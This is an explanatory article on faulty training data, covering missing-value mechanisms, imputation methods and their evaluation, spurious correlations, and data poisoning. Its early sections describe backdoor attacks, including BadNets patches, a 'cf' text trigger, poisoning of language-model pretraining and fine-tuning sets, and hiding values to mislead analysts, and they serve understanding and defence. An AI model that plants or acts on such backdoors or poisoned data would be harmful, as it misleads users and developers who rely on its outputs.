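# Missing, biased and adversarial training data: how to detect it, how to train with it, and how to test the result

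## What can be wrong with training data

Programmers write the training procedure for a machine-learning model, but the model learns from examples how to turn an X-ray into a diagnosis or predict the next word in a sentence, so it also learns the faults in those examples. Values or whole records may be missing. The data may be biased, meaning that they misrepresent some kinds of case or carry wrong labels. Someone may also have poisoned the data by adding or altering examples to change what the model does. These problems have largely separate literatures, with medical statisticians writing about missing data and security researchers about poisoning, but they all affect the same quantity, the average training loss.

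### How a model learns, and what its test set hides

Suppose a model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. Each training example pairs an input $x$ (the photograph) with a label $y$ (the right answer). The model contains a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, written $\theta$. A loss function $\ell$ gives every example a score, near zero if the model's answer fits the label and larger the further off it is. Training searches for the parameters that make the average score over all $n$ examples as small as possible:

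$$\hat{R}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

The algorithm takes a small batch of examples, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch, and repeats this with new batches, usually many thousands of times. Textbooks call this empirical risk minimisation, and *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) describes it as the standard training procedure.

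A model can learn any pattern that lowers its average training loss. If waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, using the background lowers the loss about as much as using the bird's shape, and the background is easier to learn. A link like this, which holds in the training data but not in general, is called a spurious correlation.

Developers normally check a model by holding back a random share of the examples as a test set. This catches a model that has only memorised its training examples, but it can't catch a fault that both sets share, and a random split makes the sets alike. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) recounts the case of a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays that relied on hospital-specific markers in the images. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others, so the markers predicted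 the diagnosis fairly well without any information about the lungs. A test set from the same hospitals contains the same markers, so the model scores well on it too.

The model starts making mistakes when it is used at a hospital where the markers mean something else. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. In the notation of *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022), training tries to reduce the expected loss under one distribution, $P$, but the loss that matters is the expected loss under a different distribution, $P_{\text{test}}$. An ordinary test set also comes from $P$, so it doesn't estimate the loss under $P_{\text{test}}$.

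### What each fault does to the average

Missing data can be whole records or single fields. If nobody collected a record, the sum has no term for it. A record with a blank field still has a term, but its $x_i$ is incomplete and many algorithms can't compute the term, so someone must either fill in an estimate (imputation) or discard the record.

Discarding incomplete records can bias the sample that remains. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) counted how much data hospitals held on 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care, and compared the counts with each patient's score on the anaesthetists' scale of physical health. Patients in class 4 (severe illness) had about five times as many days with laboratory results as patients in class 1 (healthy), and nearly seven times as many with medication orders. A researcher who keeps only the well-documented patients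 therefore keeps a disproportionate number of sick ones.

Bias gives terms the wrong weight or the wrong label. The weights become visible if one sorts the examples into groups, where a group is a set of examples that share some attribute, often a combination of label and circumstance such as "waterbird on a land background". With $n_g$ examples in group $g$ and an average loss $\hat{R}_g$ inside it, the same formula reads

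$$\hat{R}(\theta)=\sum_{g}\frac{n_g}{n}\,\hat{R}_g(\theta)$$

so each group counts in proportion to its size. Sagawa and colleagues built a dataset, Waterbirds, to show what follows. They pasted bird photographs onto backgrounds, most of them matching, so that only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. Those 56 carry about 1.2% of the weight. A model could get every one of them wrong and lose little more than a point of training accuracy. Their conventionally trained network reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images and 60.0% on its worst group. That second figure is worst-group accuracy: accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst. On a dataset of celebrity faces, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark, the average was 94.8% and the worst group 41.1%, less than a coin toss would score.

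The Waterbirds network classified all its training images correctly, including the 56 exceptions, so the bias did not show in its training accuracy, even when broken down by group. A large network can memorise a few dozen exceptions and still rely on the background to classify new images. This is one reason correcting bias takes more than adjusting the weights of the training examples.

The loss term for a mislabelled training example pulls the model's parameters towards the wrong answer. If the label error is in the test set, a correct answer is counted as a mistake.

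Poisoning lets an opponent write some of the terms. If $k$ of the $n$ examples are the attacker's, the loss becomes

$$\hat{R}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n-k}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)+\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ell(\theta;\tilde{x}_j,\tilde{y}_j)\right]$$

and the training algorithm, which has no idea whose terms are whose, works to reduce both sums. The crudest use of this power is to attach false labels in bulk until the model is bad at everything. Developers usually notice, since ordinary accuracy drops, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US standards agency NIST's guide to attacks, point out.

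A backdoor is harder to notice. It is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. In BadNets, the 2017 attack that Vassilev and colleagues list as the first of its kind, the attackers added a small patch to some training images and changed those images' labels to a class of their choosing. The trained classifier then put images with the patch into that class. Clean examples almost never contain the trigger, so the model can make both of the sums above small at once by behaving normally on normal inputs and as the attacker wishes on inputs with the trigger. An ordinary test set contains no triggers, so testing on it doesn't reveal the backdoor.

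A poisoned model needs two measurements, which *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) defines separately. Clean performance is how well the model does on unpoisoned data. Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker's intended behaviour occurs. Early attacks on text classifiers used the letters "cf" as a trigger. If adding "cf" to 200 hostile film reviews makes a classifier call 190 of them favourable, the attack success rate is 95%, however well the classifier does on reviews without the trigger.

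Neither number means much without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. For example, a malware detector might train on files that the public submits. An attacker who wants one malicious program to pass as harmless can submit any number of files, but may know nothing about the model. Antivirus software assigns the labels, so the attacker can't simply mark malware as safe. A defence that looks for mislabelled files would therefore be useless against this attacker, though it might well work against a corrupt member of the labelling staff.

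### The stages of training a language model

Large language models go through the same training procedure several times, each time with different data and different people who could corrupt it. In pretraining, the input $x$ is text and the label $y$ is the next token (a word or piece of a word). The corpus can be enormous because no human has to label it. Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant or an agent.

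The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence gives unusually full figures for its training data in *K2-Horizon* (2026). The team pretrained the largest of its six models on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual material, much of it synthetic (written by other models or by programs). It then trained the model on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data, including long documents and records of agents at work. This middle stage is now usual in frontier models, according to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026). In post-training, the team used reinforcement learning to train copies of the model in five areas, including search and tool use, then merged the copies and trained the merged model further on demonstrations.

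Reinforcement learning fits the formula less neatly because it has no stored answers that could be wrong. The model attempts a task, a verifier (a program or another model) scores the outcome, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. But a faulty verifier does the same harm as a faulty label, and a missing kind of task leaves a gap much as a missing record does.

All the faults described so far occur at these stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that models do worse in languages that are scarce in their training data. Outsiders can reach the pretraining corpus by putting text on web pages that developers later collect. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) follows such text through crawling, extraction and filtering to see whether it survives. Only a little has to survive, since 250 documents were enough for an attack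 in one well-known experiment. Post-training sets are much smaller and developers vet them more, but organisations often get instruction examples from crowdworkers or open communities. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that an attacker who tampers with these sets can steer safety behaviour more precisely, because they teach a model what to refuse.

### Bad data and bad inputs

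The problems above are in the training data, but even a model trained on faultless data can receive bad inputs after training. These include blurred photographs, forms with half the fields blank, and adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to produce a wrong answer. Such attackers work on the finished model and need no access to its training data (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*).

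Both problems are discussed under the term robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) attributes unintended changes in a model's output to adversarial or accidental factors in the model, its inputs or its training data. The EU AI Act groups them similarly. Its *Article 15*, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and calls for measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

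These faults need very different remedies, but it makes sense to group them because they interact. A backdoor needs the attacker to act twice, once on the training data to plant the behaviour and once on the input to trigger it. For missing values, *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (2020) considers college applicants who leave out a test score that would hurt them. If every past record were complete, the college could reject any application with a gap, and applicants would have to disclose their scores. It can't do that when its own historical data have innocent gaps, so applicants can game the model by withholding bad scores.

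### Why the cause decides the remedy

Here are five invented records from a hospital that wants to predict which patients will get worse. Lactate is a blood measurement that tends to rise in serious illness. The hospital's file does not include the last column.

| Record | Age | Heart rate | Lactate (mmol/L) | Got worse | Why the field is blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 88 | 1.1 | no | |
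| 2 | 71 | 112 | 4.3 | yes | |
| 3 | 66 | 90 | blank | no | A technician forgot to enter the result |
| 4 | 65 | 89 | blank | no | The doctor thought the patient well and ordered no test |
| 5 | 67 | 91 | blank | yes | The data supplier removed a high reading to hide its link with the outcome |

Filling the blank in record 3 with an estimate from similar patients is reasonable, and dropping the record loses only a little data. *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data* uses this sort of lapse as its example of a blank unrelated to the patient's health.

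The same estimate is wrong for record 4. Doctors test the people they are worried about, so the tested patients have higher readings than the untested ones would, and the blank is evidence of health. *Preserving Informative Presence* measured the value of such evidence in an early-warning model for hospital patients. The model used only age and five vital signs. Adding whether anyone had ordered laboratory tests, without the results, raised its AUROC (the chance that it ranks a patient who had the event above one who did not) from 0.831 to 0.849. The paper also found that filling blanks with statistical estimates did worse than assuming normal values. The gain is modest and presumably lasts only as long as doctors keep the same ordering habits, but it is evidence against filling every gap with the best available guess.

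Neither approach helps with record 5, because both depend on values that the supplier chose to leave visible. *Deception by Omission* (Koyuncu, Yener and colleagues, 2023) describes how an adversary can mislead an analyst by choosing which values to hide when it can't alter records, for example because sensors sign their readings cryptographically. The adversary picks a false distribution for the analyst to believe. For each record it computes $\Lambda(x)$, the ratio of the values' probability under the false distribution to their probability under the true one, and leaves the values visible with probability $\Lambda(x)/\Lambda_{\max}$, where $\Lambda_{\max}$ is the largest such ratio. Every visible value is genuine, yet together they look like a sample from the false distribution. An analyst who assumes that the blanks depend only on visible values then finds that the false account of cause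 and effect fits best.

The attack can work without leaving a suspicious number of gaps. In *Exploiting the Data Gap*, Koyuncu, Gittens and Yener (2024) made statistically significant features look insignificant with under 20% of values missing, in experiments on real data that included Californian house prices. Yet Fendley and colleagues found almost nothing on poisoning by deletion in the language-model literature. The remedy for record 5 is to get the readings from the hospital itself, or to compare them with a source that the supplier doesn't control.

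In general, the last column can't be inferred from the others. Statisticians classify missing values as MCAR (unrelated to the data), MAR (dependent only on observed values) or MNAR (dependent on the missing values themselves), but *Prediction Pipeline Selection for Incomplete Clinical Data via Missingness Fingerprints* notes that in clinical records the true mechanism is rarely known and often mixed. Other faults are similarly hard to identify. A cluster of odd-looking examples might be poisoned data, label errors, or data from a small group of real people.

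The work therefore has four steps, taken in order. The first is to establish who collected the data, by what rule, and who could have changed them along the way. The second is to look for faults, using that history to judge which are likely. The third is to correct the faults by changing the examples or their weights, or to contain them by training in a way that limits the damage a bad example can do. The fourth is to test the result on data that don't share the original fault, and against an attacker who knows about the defence.

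Doing this out of order can destroy evidence. Imputation erases the record of which fields were blank, unless someone saves it first. Many filters against poisoned data remove whatever looks unusual. If someone runs one on the Waterbirds dataset without checking where the pictures came from, it might well remove the 56 waterbirds on land first.

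## Finding out why values are missing and filling them in

To estimate an average or a drug's effect from a table with blanks, an analyst needs to know how the blanks relate to the values that would have filled them. Statisticians write this relation as a probability. Let $X$ be the complete table, made up of the recorded values, $X_{\text{obs}}$, and the missing ones, $X_{\text{mis}}$. Let the mask $M$ be a table of the same shape with a 1 wherever a value is missing and a 0 elsewhere. The statistician Donald Rubin distinguished three mechanisms by which values go missing in 1976, and *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation* (Fan, 2026) defines them by what the mask depends on. The table below applies them to a survey that asks 1,000 women and 1,000 men for their body weight.

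| Mechanism | Condition | Why weights are blank |
|---|---|---|
| MCAR, missing completely at random | $P(M\mid X)=P(M)$ | The scale's batteries ran out one afternoon |
| MAR, missing at random | $P(M\mid X)=P(M\mid X_{\text{obs}})$ | Men withhold their weight more often than women, whatever they weigh |
| MNAR, missing not at random | $P(M\mid X)$ depends on $X_{\text{mis}}$ even given $X_{\text{obs}}$ | Heavier people withhold their weight more often |

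The flat batteries cost information but cause no bias, since the remaining weights are a random sample of them all. When men withhold more often, the average of the recorded weights is too low, but the men who answered still resemble the men who didn't. In symbols,

$$f(x_{\text{mis}}\mid x_{\text{obs}},m)=f(x_{\text{mis}}\mid x_{\text{obs}})$$

which Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, prove to be equivalent to the MAR condition in the table. This is why imputation can work at all. When heavier people withhold more often, the men who answered are lighter than the men who didn't, and the recorded weights contain no information about how much lighter.

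MAR has a second advantage. Suppose the analyst wants to estimate some parameters $\theta$ of the data, such as a mean. The probability of what is on record involves an integral over everything that isn't, but under MAR the mask's factor doesn't contain $x_{\text{mis}}$ and comes outside the integral:

$$\int f(x_{\text{obs}},x_{\text{mis}}\mid\theta)\,P(m\mid x_{\text{obs}})\,dx_{\text{mis}}=f(x_{\text{obs}}\mid\theta)\,P(m\mid x_{\text{obs}})$$

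If the parameters of the two factors are unrelated, the analyst can then estimate $\theta$ from the first factor without modeling why values are missing.

Whether a mechanism counts as MAR depends on which columns the table has. If the survey had not recorded sex, the weights would be MNAR, because men are heavier on average and less likely to report their weight, and nothing else in the table would account for that difference. Van Buuren's *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives a similar example of a scale that fails more often on soft surfaces. The missing readings are MAR only if the table records the surface.

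### Looking for the cause

The easiest check is to count how often each pattern of missing values (each distinct row of the mask) occurs. Columns that go blank together often share a cause, such as a questionnaire page that people skipped or a hospital that never collected those fields. In one example from Fan's review, a broken sensor in a chemical plant blanks one variable for a stretch of time, while a shutdown blanks all of them.

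The analyst next tries to predict the mask of one incomplete column by training an ordinary classifier on the other columns, with the mask's zeros and ones as labels. If the classifier beats chance on records it hasn't seen, the values aren't MCAR, and any later imputation should include the columns it relied on. Failing to beat chance is much weaker evidence that they are MCAR, because whether a value is missing might still depend on the value itself. Little's chi-squared test is a formal test of MCAR, but *One Pipeline, Many Transformers* (Feitelberg, Saha and colleagues, 2025) points out that it has low power in small data sets.

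Some causes of missing values don't show in the table, so someone has to ask the people who collected the data. Who decides whether to take the measurement? What does the instrument record when a reading is off its scale? Did the form change halfway through? Does a blank mean "refused", "not asked" or "not applicable", and could a zero mean any of these? In data on gene activity in single cells, for example, a zero may mean that a gene is inactive or that the machine failed to detect its activity.

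The most direct way to find out why values are missing is to collect some of them. Suppose 500 of the men left their weight blank, and interviewers weigh a random 60 of them. If a model fitted to the other men predicts an average of 85 kg for these 60 but they average 92 kg, the weights are MNAR, and the analyst can estimate the gap as 7 kg. One weakness of this method is that people who refuse again may differ from those who agree.

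### Why the recorded data can't separate MAR from MNAR

Suppose 100 people are asked a yes-or-no question, and 60 say yes, 20 say no and 20 leave it blank. If the people who left it blank would have answered in the same proportions as the rest, 75% of the whole group would say yes. If they would all have said no, the figure would be 60%. The recorded counts fit both of these figures and any in between.

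Molenberghs and colleagues prove that this happens with any incomplete data set. They start from a fitted MNAR model and split it into two factors:

$$f(x_{\text{obs}},m)\times f(x_{\text{mis}}\mid x_{\text{obs}},m)$$

Only the first factor affects the fit to the recorded data, because the second integrates to one whatever form it takes. Replacing the second factor with $f(x_{\text{mis}}\mid x_{\text{obs}})$, computed from the same fitted model, gives an MAR model with exactly the same fit but different predictions for the missing values. Statistical tests of MAR against MNAR exist, but each assumes that a particular MNAR model is correct, and the data can't confirm that assumption.

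An analyst can still do a sensitivity analysis, which means computing the answer under several assumptions to see how much it changes. Molenberghs and colleagues illustrate this with a poll that the Slovenian government took a month before the December 1990 vote on independence. The government asked 2,074 people whether they favoured independence, whether they favoured secession from Yugoslavia, and whether they would vote. Staying at home counted as a no, so the aim was to estimate the share who would turn out and vote yes. Only 1,454 people gave a definite answer to all three questions.

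| Assumption about the "don't know" answers | Estimated yes share |
|---|---|
| Drop everyone with a "don't know" | 92.8% |
| MAR, using the questions on independence and turnout | 89.2% |
| MAR, also using the question on secession | 88.3% |
| One MNAR model | 78.2% |
| Every "don't know" means no | 69.4% |
| Every "don't know" means yes | 90.4% |
| The actual vote | 88.5% |

The estimate from complete answers can't be right even for the people polled, because it is higher than counting every "don't know" as a yes would give. Dropping incomplete answers removed people who had given a definite no to one question and "don't know" to another. The MAR estimates came within a percentage point of the official result, and adding a related question brought the estimate closer. Molenberghs and colleagues take this as support for making MAR the main analysis. But this is a single case, and opinions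 could have changed in the four weeks between the poll and the vote. Without the official result, an analyst would have had no reason from the data to prefer 88% to 78%.

### Four ways to estimate a quantity

In one version of the weight survey, 900 of the women and 500 of the men answered, and the blanks are MAR given sex. Women average 70 kg and men 85 kg, and the true overall average is 77.5 kg.

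Deletion means averaging only the 1,400 recorded weights, which gives 75.4 kg because men are under-represented among them. Deletion is unbiased under MCAR but shrinks the sample. Heymans and Twisk (2022), in *Handling missing data in clinical research*, add that it can also be valid in some MAR situations. The standard example is a regression in which the chance of a missing value depends on the predictors and, given those predictors, not on the outcome.

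Inverse-probability weighting also uses only the complete records, but counts each one in proportion to how many similar people it has to represent. The analyst estimates each person's probability $\hat p_i$ of answering and computes

$$\hat\mu=\frac{\sum_i (1-M_i)\,x_i/\hat p_i}{\sum_i (1-M_i)/\hat p_i}$$

Here each woman who answered gets a weight of 1/0.9 and each man 1/0.5, and the estimate is 77.5 kg. The same method can correct samples that are unrepresentative for other reasons. It needs a good model of who answers, and its estimates can be erratic when some people's probabilities of answering are small, since a person with a 2% chance of answering counts as fifty people. The method also discards the information in incomplete records.

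Single imputation fills in each missing value once. Assigning 85 kg to every man and 70 kg to every woman who didn't give a weight also produces the correct average, 77.5 kg. But the 600 filled-in weights all equal the average for their sex, so the standard deviation comes out too small. The standard error is also too small, because the software treats all 2,000 weights as measured when people supplied only 1,400. Adding random noise to each filled-in weight would correct the standard deviation, but the standard error would still be too small.

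Multiple imputation deals with the false confidence by filling the blanks several times with different random draws. The analyst runs the same analysis on each completed table and combines the results, using the variation between them to measure how much uncertainty the blanks have added. *Missing data mechanism*, part of an online statistics text, uses simulations to compare multiple imputation with deletion for estimating adjusted odds ratios, a common measure of risk in medicine. Multiple imputation came close to the true values under MCAR and MAR, deletion did so only under MCAR, and neither did under MNAR.

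### Chained equations, step by step

The usual way to make the draws when several columns have blanks is an algorithm called multiple imputation by chained equations, or MICE. It deals with one column at a time, as Van Buuren's *Fully conditional specification* describes:

1. Choose a model for each incomplete column that predicts it from the others, for example a linear regression for weight and a logistic regression for smoking.
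2. Fill every blank with a value drawn at random from the recorded values in its column.
3. Take the first incomplete column and discard its filled-in values. Fit its model on the rows where that column has a recorded value, using the current fills in the other columns.
4. Draw a set of model parameters from the range that the data allow, instead of taking the best fit. Then draw a new value for each blank from the distribution that the model predicts for that row.
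5. Do the same for each of the other incomplete columns. One pass through them all is an iteration.
6. Repeat for five to twenty iterations and keep the final table.
7. Run steps 2 to 6 again from the start, with new random draws, until there are $m$ completed tables.

Five iterations are usually enough because the random draws quickly erase the influence of the starting values. To check convergence, the analyst plots the mean and standard deviation of the imputed values against the iteration number, with one line for each of the $m$ runs. The lines should overlap and show no trend. Convergence is slower when columns are highly correlated or most values are missing, so five iterations may not be enough in those cases.

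Columns calculated from other columns cause a less visible problem. If a table has height, weight and body-mass index, and the algorithm imputes all three separately, it can produce records whose index doesn't match their height and weight, and then use those records to impute other values. It is safer to impute height and weight and calculate the index from them.

A theoretical objection is that separate models for each column may contradict each other, meaning that no joint distribution has all of them as its conditional distributions. Van Buuren reports that badly contradictory models did only minimal harm to the estimates in simulations, and considers it more important that each model fits its own column well. The imputation models should be at least as general as the later analysis. If the analysis will relate weight to blood pressure, the model that imputes weight has to include blood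 pressure. Otherwise the imputed weights will be unrelated to blood pressure and will weaken the estimated relation.

### Combining the results

Each of the $m$ completed tables yields an estimate $\hat Q_i$ and its usual variance $\hat W_i$ (the square of its standard error). Rubin's rules, as given in SAS's *The MI Procedure*, combine them:

$$\bar Q=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\hat Q_i,\qquad \bar W=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\hat W_i,\qquad B=\frac1{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^m(\hat Q_i-\bar Q)^2,\qquad T=\bar W+\Big(1+\frac1m\Big)B$$

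$\bar W$ is the uncertainty that would exist without any blanks, $B$ is the uncertainty the blanks add, and $B/m$ is the further uncertainty from drawing only $m$ tables.

Suppose five tables give estimates of 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3, with a mean within-imputation variance of 0.04. The pooled estimate $\bar Q$ is 1.1. The squared deviations from it add up to 0.10, so $B=0.10/4=0.025$ and

$$T=0.04+1.2\times0.025=0.07$$

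The standard error is $\sqrt{0.07}\approx0.26$, whereas an analyst who used only one filled-in table would have reported about 0.20. Under the rules, the confidence interval is based on a $t$ distribution with $(m-1)\left[1+\bar W/\big((1+\tfrac1m)B\big)\right]^2$ degrees of freedom, here about 22, and runs from 0.55 to 1.65. Drawing thousands of tables would reduce $T$ only to 0.065, because more draws can't recover the missing information.

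The rules assume that the imputation method allows for uncertainty about its own parameters, as step 4 does. Näf (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Modern Imputation*, warns that with popular methods based on decision trees, which skip this, Rubin's rules tend to make confidence intervals too short. Näf suggests a bootstrap instead. The analyst draws $L$ new data sets from the original by sampling records with replacement, imputes each one, computes the estimate $\theta^*_l$ each time, and takes as the standard error

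$$\sigma^*=\sqrt{\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}(\hat\theta-\theta^*_l)^2}$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the estimate from the original data after imputation. (The formula as printed in the guide lacks the division by $L$.) In Näf's tests on a deliberately difficult MAR problem with 2,000 records, intervals built this way with three tree-based methods contained the true value about as often as they should. With 1,000 records, two of the three fell short. Näf says plainly that there is no deep theory behind the procedure, and it is slow, since it repeats the whole imputation $L$ times.

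### Choosing an imputation method

Choosing the imputation method with the lowest prediction error can mean choosing the wrong one. This error is measured by hiding some recorded values, imputing them, and comparing the results with the originals, usually by the root mean squared error (RMSE). Grzesiak, Muller and colleagues (2025) use a simulation to show why this can fail in *Do we Need Dozens of Methods for Real World Missing Value Imputation?*. They generated 5,000 pairs of correlated values $(X_1,X_2)$ and blanked about half of the $X_1$ values completely at random. One method filled each blank with the value predicted by a regression. The other fitted the same kind of regression but drew each value at random from the distribution around the prediction. They then estimated the slope of $X_2$ on $X_1$, whose true value was 1.

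| Method | RMSE | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in the prediction | 0.60 | about 1.5 |
| Draw around the prediction | 0.84 | about 1.01 |
| Delete incomplete pairs | | about 1.03 |

The method with the lower error gave a slope that was 50% too high, which is much worse than no imputation. The slope is the covariance of the two variables divided by the variance of $X_1$. Predicted values all lie exactly on the regression line, so they keep the covariance but reduce the variance, and the ratio rises. Random draws restore the variance, but they also add a second, independent error to the unavoidable first one. This multiplies the RMSE by about $\sqrt2$, almost exactly the increase from 0.60 to 0.84. The noise that makes the imputed table realistic therefore also raises its RMSE.

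Testing on a later analysis doesn't reliably reveal the problem either. When Grzesiak and colleagues regressed $X_1$ on $X_2$ instead, the two methods looked about equally good, because that slope doesn't involve the variance of $X_1$. For a model used only to predict an outcome, a simple fill can be enough.

A distributional measure asks whether the imputed table as a whole resembles the original. Grzesiak and colleagues use the energy distance. If $X$ and $X'$ are random rows from the original table and $Y$ and $Y'$ random rows from the imputed one, it is

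$$2\,\mathbb E\lVert X-Y\rVert-\mathbb E\lVert X-X'\rVert-\mathbb E\lVert Y-Y'\rVert$$

and it equals zero only when the two distributions are the same.

They used this measure to compare 73 algorithms on a stated 24 data sets, although their table lists 31. They deleted 10%, 20% or 30% of the values in the complete data sets by MCAR and MAR mechanisms. Versions of chained equations ranked highest. The best overall was mice_cart, which uses a decision tree to group records and fills each blank with a recorded value from the same group. Next came mice_pmm, which copies a value from a record with a similar prediction, and aregImpute. Neural-network methods such as GAIN and MIWAE are popular but did consistently worse. On purely numerical data, 30 of the 70 applicable methods crashed, timed out or returned faulty output at least once. Only 23 of the 73 could handle categories without creating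 new ones.

The benchmark also covers data sets with natural gaps, where the true values are unknown. Here the researchers ranked 19 methods by a score from Näf, Grzesiak and Scornet (2025), in *How to rank imputation methods?*. The score hides a recorded value $y$, has the method impute it several times, and compares the draws $Z$ and $Z'$ with it:

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E|Z-Z'|-\mathbb E|Z-y|$$

A higher score is better. The second term rewards draws close to the hidden value and the first rewards spread, so a method that repeats the same guess scores badly. The method that scored highest was mice_rf, which uses many trees instead of one and so has more recorded values to draw from. Both mice_pmm and mice_cart again did well.

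This ranking relies on a MAR assumption. The score is calculated by hiding recorded values, so it measures how well a method would fill the real blanks only if recorded and missing values are distributed alike once the other columns are taken into account. Näf and colleagues need a condition beyond ordinary MAR to prove that the score favours the true distribution. The benchmark also excluded every method designed for MNAR data, used no data set with more than 296 columns, and ran each method on its default settings. It is good evidence for starting with mice_cart, mice_rf or mice_pmm on a medium-sized table whose blanks are plausibly MAR. For tables with fewer than about 200 records, Näf thinks a linear regression with random noise may work better.

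Newer methods are often tested only on how accurately they guess individual missing values. Feitelberg and colleagues trained a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) on about 1.2 million synthetic tables, and report that it beats 14 established methods on RMSE across 42 data sets and 11 patterns of missingness, nine of them MNAR. That supports using it to guess individual values, but doesn't show whether a slope or a variance calculated from its output would be right.

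### Allowing for MNAR

*MCAR, MAR, MNAR*, from an online statistics text, describes the common practice of running multiple imputation under MAR and then varying that assumption. The imputation model includes every variable that might be related to the chance that a value is missing. The simplest way to vary the assumption is to add a constant $\delta$ to each imputed value and repeat the analysis. In the weight survey, 30% of the values are imputed, so adding $\delta$ kilograms to each imputed value raises the estimated average by $0.3\,\delta$ kilograms.

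The estimate under MAR is 77.5 kg. Ignoring sampling error, a claim that the average is above 76 kg fails only if the people who withheld their weight are, on average, at least 5 kg lighter than people of the same sex who gave it. That is hard to believe if people mostly withhold their weight because they are heavy. A claim that the average is below 78 kg is much weaker, since it fails if those who withheld their weight are just 1.7 kg heavier. If the interviewers had found the 7 kg gap among the men, applying it to all 500 men who withheld their weight would raise the estimate to about 79.3 kg.

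## Predicting from incomplete inputs

Missing values are a problem when a model is used as well as when it is trained. A hospital's early-warning model, for example, has to make predictions for new patients whose lactate hasn't been measured, one patient at a time. Estimating an average or a slope requires the filled-in table to resemble the true one, but for prediction a filled-in value can be plainly wrong as long as the model can distinguish it from a measured one.

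Suppose the hospital enters 0 for every missing lactate. No living patient has a lactate of 0, and the zeros would distort an average. But a flexible model can learn that 0 means nobody ordered the test and base its prediction on what happened to untested patients in the training records.

If $M$ is the mask that marks the missing fields, the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is

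$$\tilde f(x_{\text{obs}},m)=\mathbb E[\,Y\mid X_{\text{obs}}=x_{\text{obs}},\,M=m\,]$$

A predictor for incomplete inputs is in effect a separate function for each pattern of missing fields, and $d$ fields can have $2^d$ patterns. Training one model per pattern (pattern sub-models) is workable with two or three incomplete fields. With ten, there are 1,024 patterns, and most will have too few records to learn from.

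### Why almost any filled-in value can work

The usual alternative is to impute first and train a single model on the completed table. Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2021), in *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?*, proved that with unlimited data this doesn't make predictions less accurate. Let $\Phi$ be a rule that fills each blank with a smooth function of the observed values, possibly a constant, and let $g_\Phi$ be the function of the completed data with the smallest expected squared error. Then for almost every $\Phi$, applying $g_\Phi$ to the completed record gives the best possible prediction $\tilde f$, whether the values are MCAR, MAR or MNAR.

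The proof is geometric. With two measurements, complete records are scattered over a plane. Filling in a missing second measurement with its mean puts the record on a horizontal line, and doing the same for a missing first measurement puts it on a vertical line. A complete record with continuous values has zero probability of landing exactly on either line, and the lines cross at only one point. A record's position after filling in therefore almost always shows which values were missing, so one function can take the right values for complete records across the plane and different values along each line. The same argument works in three dimensions, with surfaces and curves in place of the lines.

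"Almost every" excludes rules that map two patterns of missing values to the same set of points. If two sensors measure different things and the rule fills each blank with the other sensor's reading, the model gets two equal readings whichever sensor fails, so its inputs don't show which one failed.

The theorem assumes a learner that finds the best function given enough data. It also assumes continuous inputs, because in a column that counts previous admissions, a filled-in 0 looks the same as a real 0. The filling rule must be deterministic. Multiple imputation uses random draws, which help with estimation but scatter the filled-in records among the complete ones and so hide which values were missing. The theorem holds for any missingness mechanism, as long as the mechanism is the same in use as in training.

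With limited data, the choice of imputation matters because it can make $g_\Phi$ hard to learn. Suppose the outcome is the square of a measurement $X$ with mean 0 and variance 1, and some values are missing completely at random. Mean imputation fills in 0. Complete records with $X$ near 0 have outcomes near 0, but the records with a filled-in 0 have an average outcome of 1. The best function is therefore $x^2$ everywhere except at exactly 0, where it jumps to 1. Le Morvan and colleagues show that such jumps usually occur even when each missing value is replaced by its exact conditional mean, unless the true relation has a special form, such as a linear one. Standard neural networks can only learn continuous functions. Even so, in their simulations with 50 variables, half the values missing and 100,000 training records, a network trained on ideal imputations came close to the best possible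 score.

### Constants, indicators, trees and masking

Constant imputation puts the same value in every blank of a column, usually the mean or zero. It is fast, works on a single new record, and needs no outcome. (Multiple imputation for estimation normally uses the outcome to fill in the predictors, which is impossible when the outcome is what one wants to predict.)

A missingness indicator is an extra input for each column, 1 if the value was missing and 0 otherwise. It marks which values were filled in, even when they look like real ones, but it doubles the number of inputs. In the squared-measurement example, the indicator $m$ removes the jump, because the model can learn $(1-m)x^2+m$.

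Decision trees can handle missing values without imputation. A tree sorts records by questions such as "is lactate above 2?", and at each question the training algorithm can send all the records with no lactate value left, right or into their own branch, whichever reduces the prediction error most. XGBoost, a widely used program that adds up the predictions of many small trees, handles missing values in roughly this way.

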